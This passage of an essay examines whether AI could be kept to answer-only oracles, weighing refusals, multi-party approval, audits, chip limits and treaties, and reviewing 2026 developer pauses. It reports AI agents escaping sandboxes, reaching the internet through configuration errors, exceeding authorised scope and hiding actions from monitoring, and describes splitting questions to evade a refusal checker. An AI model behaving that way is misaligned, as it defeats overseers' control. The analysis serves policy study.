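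Some people would prefer answers to agents even at the same price, but a developer that sells agents can usually sell answers from the same model too. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and 10 million people want to use it, but 1 million of them want only answers. A developer that serves everyone needs $200 from each customer to recover that cost. A developer that sells only answers needs $2,000 from each, even if all 1 million buy from it. It could train a smaller model, but then its answers would probably be worse.

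Governments could pay for answer-only systems that the market won't support. Aguirre proposes an American "Apollo project" for controllable AI, including public investment in AI for science, and LawZero hopes to raise hundreds of millions of dollars with government help. With enough public money, a developer could offer a very good oracle without competing for customers. But a private company that used the oracle would still gain by adding a wrapper that turns it into an agent, and a better oracle would make that agent more useful.

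## Whether operators can hold to a restriction

If a good oracle doesn't remove the temptation to build an agent, operators have to resist that temptation or be forced to. Some researchers see this as a reason to give up on oracles. Steve Byrnes disagreed in 2019, arguing that people will have to resist some temptation whichever kind of AI they build.

### Why an oracle rule might be easier to keep

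Steve Byrnes argued that any safe design will be less powerful than some less safe one. An agent that limits its own effects on the world, for example, gets less done than one that doesn't. So however good safe AI becomes, somebody will want to try a more powerful and less safe version, and at some point people will have to agree not to build it. Byrnes asked why they shouldn't agree to stop at the oracle stage, since honest oracles could already speed up invention and help people think through their decisions.

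He then argued that such an agreement would be easier to keep, partly because he hoped a technical barrier would separate an oracle from a free-roaming agent. He put more weight on having a simple rule that outsiders could check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An inspector could at least look for a network cable or a robot arm. A rule that allowed low-impact agents would require someone to define how low is low enough, and Byrnes expected that definition to be complicated, blurry and unenforceable.

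As Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, groups with opposed values could agree on what a safe oracle is. They could therefore accept the same rule without first deciding whose values an agent should have.

Byrnes thought the rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives, but he didn't think it would be easy everywhere and forever, or that it would remove every risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to leave narrow robots and automated systems legal, and wasn't sure where to draw the line.

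One of Byrnes's readers also objected that an oracle can't change only the pixels on a screen, because it also changes the voltages in its transistors and the brain of whoever reads the answer. The objection is true but minor, since inspectors enforce many rules that a physicist would find vague. Byrnes replied that he was assuming people had already built an honest oracle that didn't try to exploit gaps in the restriction.

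Another reader cited a 2012 argument by Goertzel and Pitt that governments may be unable to restrict general AI, because they are unlikely to restrict narrow AI and no clear line separates the two. Byrnes accepted that his comparison would be moot if nobody could enforce either kind of rule. The reader who had brought up the transistors also thought that unconstrained agents would essentially always outperform people with oracles, so a world of oracles could only be transitional. When Byrnes disowned the essay in 2022, he didn't say which of its arguments he had given up.

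The comparison still seems right, because an inspector can more easily check for a network cable than check that a system's impact is low. But the rule covers only what the oracle does. The drug company could point a camera at the screen and have a program read the text, carry out the instructions, and type in the results. The company would then have an agent, even though the oracle itself output only pixels.

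An operator who asks for an agent design doesn't break the rule either, at least until the agent runs, and by then other people may have copies of the design. To work, a restriction would also have to cover what people ask the oracle and what they do with its answers, neither of which an inspector can see by looking at the machine.

### Who would enforce it

People have suggested several ways to restrain an operator, and each depends on somebody different.

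| Measure | Who enforces it | What counts as a breach | How somebody could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions about agent design | The oracle's owner | An answer that helps a customer build an agent | Read the record of questions and answers |
| Approval by several parties | Everyone who holds part of the key | A question that reaches the oracle without every approval | Compare the oracle's record with each party's own |
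| Outside audits | Auditors, backed by a contract or a regulator | A hidden record or an undeclared connection | Inspect the systems, run tests, talk to staff |
| Limits on computing power | Governments that control chips and data centres | Training a system above the limit | Track chip sales and electricity use |
| A treaty | The states that sign it | A secret state project, or a firm that its government ignores | Send inspectors, gather intelligence, hear from defectors |

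### Refusals and divided questions

Suppose the drug company rents its oracle from a developer that has trained it to refuse questions about building agents. The company's engineer asks for a program to run the whole search for a treatment, and the oracle refuses. Over the next month, the engineer asks these questions instead:

- How can laboratory software keep useful notes over hundreds of tests?
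- How can it recognise that a line of testing has stopped producing results?
- How should it choose the next test when money is short?
- How can it place an order with a supplier?

Any company with laboratory robots might reasonably ask these four questions, and a developer that refused to answer any of them would annoy many honest customers. But an engineer with all four answers, and a few more to fill the gaps, would have most of the design for an agent.

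Dividing the question does give the developer more chances to notice. If the engineer needs 200 harmless-looking questions and a checking program has a one in 200 chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one about 63% of the time. If the chance is one in 1,000, this falls to 18%. But innocent questions may set off the checker just as often. At one in 1,000, a developer that receives a million innocent questions a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, and the engineer's one flag would look like all the others.

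The developer would do better to review each customer's questions together, because the four above reveal more together than separately. But it would still miss an engineer who spread them over several accounts or several developers' oracles.

Another option, suggested in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, is to limit an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to manipulate anyone. This would also slow down a customer who wanted an agent design. An answer with three possibilities carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so a one-megabyte program would take about five million answers, or roughly 138 years at 100 questions a day.

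However, an engineer who already had 1,000 candidate designs could use ten yes-or-no questions to find the one that works, halving the list each time. The limit protects best against people who know very little. It would also stop the drug company from getting the treatment plan it was paying for.

### Approvals and audits

Refusals restrain customers, but an operator who owns the oracle can switch the refusals off. To prevent this, several parties could each hold part of a key, so that a question reaches the oracle only when all of them approve. The drug company might share control with a regulator and a hospital. If each party wrongly approves one harmful question in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful question in 1,000 gets through. If all three take advice from the same expert, the rate may be closer to one in ten.

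Requiring three signatures would work better for a few major questions than for everyday use. Chemists who ask 300 questions a day can't wait for approval of each one. The parties would probably start approving whole categories, such as anything about laboratory software, which would easily include the engineer's four questions.

The key also protects only one copy of the oracle, so anyone who steals the oracle's files can run it elsewhere without permission. Anthropic has treated such theft as a serious risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes the company's October 2026 prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect its models.

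Auditors could check whether a company keeps to an arrangement like this. AI companies have recently begun to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have the same access as employees. In October 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

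The review is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but the company still decides how much they see. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also expects that a company could easily game a written risk report. He thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one safety framework for the law and another "for real".

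Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that could give evaluators more power by requiring every leading developer to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors. The law would also let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Even an auditor with full access might not find a hidden wrapper. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI's engineers had overlooked these routes even though they wanted to close them. An auditor could just as easily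 overlook a route that somebody had opened on purpose and tried to hide.

### Chips and thresholds

A reader of Byrnes's essay thought any AI regulation would have to work through computer chips. Large computing centres are expensive and use a lot of electricity, only a few places make the chips, and nobody can make them in a basement. Officials could therefore limit dangerous research without monitoring every programmer. The reader warned that this might backfire if computing power built up in the meantime and made later progress very sudden.

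Governments could enforce a limit on chips much more easily than a rule about what operators ask an oracle. The limit might stop an operator who wanted to train a new agent from an oracle's design, but it would do little about a wrapper, which runs on computers that the drug company already owns. An oracle could also weaken the limit by finding designs that need less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a limit set at one eighth of today's requirement would stop working after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and people who use chips for other things would object more each time.

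Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. A regulator would block models above a given capability level unless their developers had improved safety to match, though Diario TI notes that he gave no values for the thresholds. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure has a weakness because laboratories calculate it differently.

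A bigger problem with using perplexity to keep operators to oracles is that a model has the same perplexity whether it only answers questions in isolation or runs a laboratory through a wrapper. A threshold could limit how good an oracle becomes at designing agents, but it can't show whether anyone has connected the oracle to anything.

Companies might prefer to agree on limits among themselves, but courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. So even operators who trust each other may need a government's permission before they can agree to hold back.

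### Two older restrictions

Scientists have restrained themselves before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the work could create dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules that its grant holders had to follow.

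The pause had several advantages that a restriction on oracles would lack. It lasted only about seven months, and scientists knew that they would soon meet to discuss ending it. It covered only a few kinds of experiment. Few laboratories had the skill to break it, and many of the American ones depended on the same agency for money.

Competition made the rules that followed harder to keep. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the rat insulin gene and used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work with a ring that was already certified. A journalist made the breach public months later. Nobody was harmed, but the group had broken the rule less than a year after the NIH issued it, while pursuing a valuable product.

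States can hide a breach for much longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

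Other governments learned most of what they knew about the programme from defectors, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Agent designs are even harder to police, since a state or company could ask an oracle for one without any suspicious equipment. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the convention, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. Similar concerns now hinder evaluators at AI companies.

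The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Its officials thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so they hardly wanted them. An operator who sees little use for an agent could also do without one fairly easily, but the drug company wants one a great deal.

### What developers did in 2026

No leading AI developer has tried to restrict its AI to answering questions, but several tried to keep to weaker limits in 2026. Anthropic, the first to loosen one, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the racing model of Armstrong,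 Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team takes only the precautions its lead allows.

OpenAI stopped some of its work, but only after accidents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs. The company paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

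In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also given up the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

These decisions are evidence that an operator with strong rivals can stop for a week or two and withhold a model it had planned to sell. They are weaker evidence that it could hold to a lasting restriction. Each time, OpenAI could cite a recent failure, whereas an operator considering an agent design may have had none. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again.

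Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models before the next accident, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. On September 29, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's essay.

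*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law that includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. This comes close to a restriction on what an operator may ask. Under such a rule, the drug company could ask a new oracle about kidneys on the first day but would have to wait before asking it for a better oracle.

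Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85 km/h.

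*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". The delays were short because researchers carried on with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the explanation is convincing, because an operator that can't ask its newest oracle a question can usually ask the previous one.

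It would also be hard to know whether Anthropic was keeping to its own rule. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as improving capabilities. For example, a researcher who asks a new model how to make training more predictable could honestly call the work either one.

Tech Trenches has the same complaint about a longer delay that Amodei announced in the essay. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when training begins. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

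Some of Anthropic's restraint seems to have hurt it competitively. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. The company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

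Amodei thinks that restraint can also bring a company advantages. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could weaken the pressure from rivals, since a company would gain good staff by being careful. It probably works best for practices that require a company to give up little compared with the value of the staff. Amodei admits that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that a company can set the same example from second place, and that by racing, Anthropic encourages others to race.

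Amodei doesn't expect such incentives to be enough. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day, a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safeguards improved. According to UA.News, OpenAI wants the whole industry to share such rules so that careful companies don't lose to reckless ones, but it didn't say what would happen to a company that broke them.

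None of these proposals would have brought anyone back to oracles. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the companies' plans concern how fast they build agents and how closely people watch those agents. OpenAI came nearest to an oracle rule during its September pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, quoted the company as pausing "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Under that wording, people could still ask the models questions, provided the models had no tools. OpenAI kept to this for 11 days, and for part of that time ran teams of agents to test its new defences.
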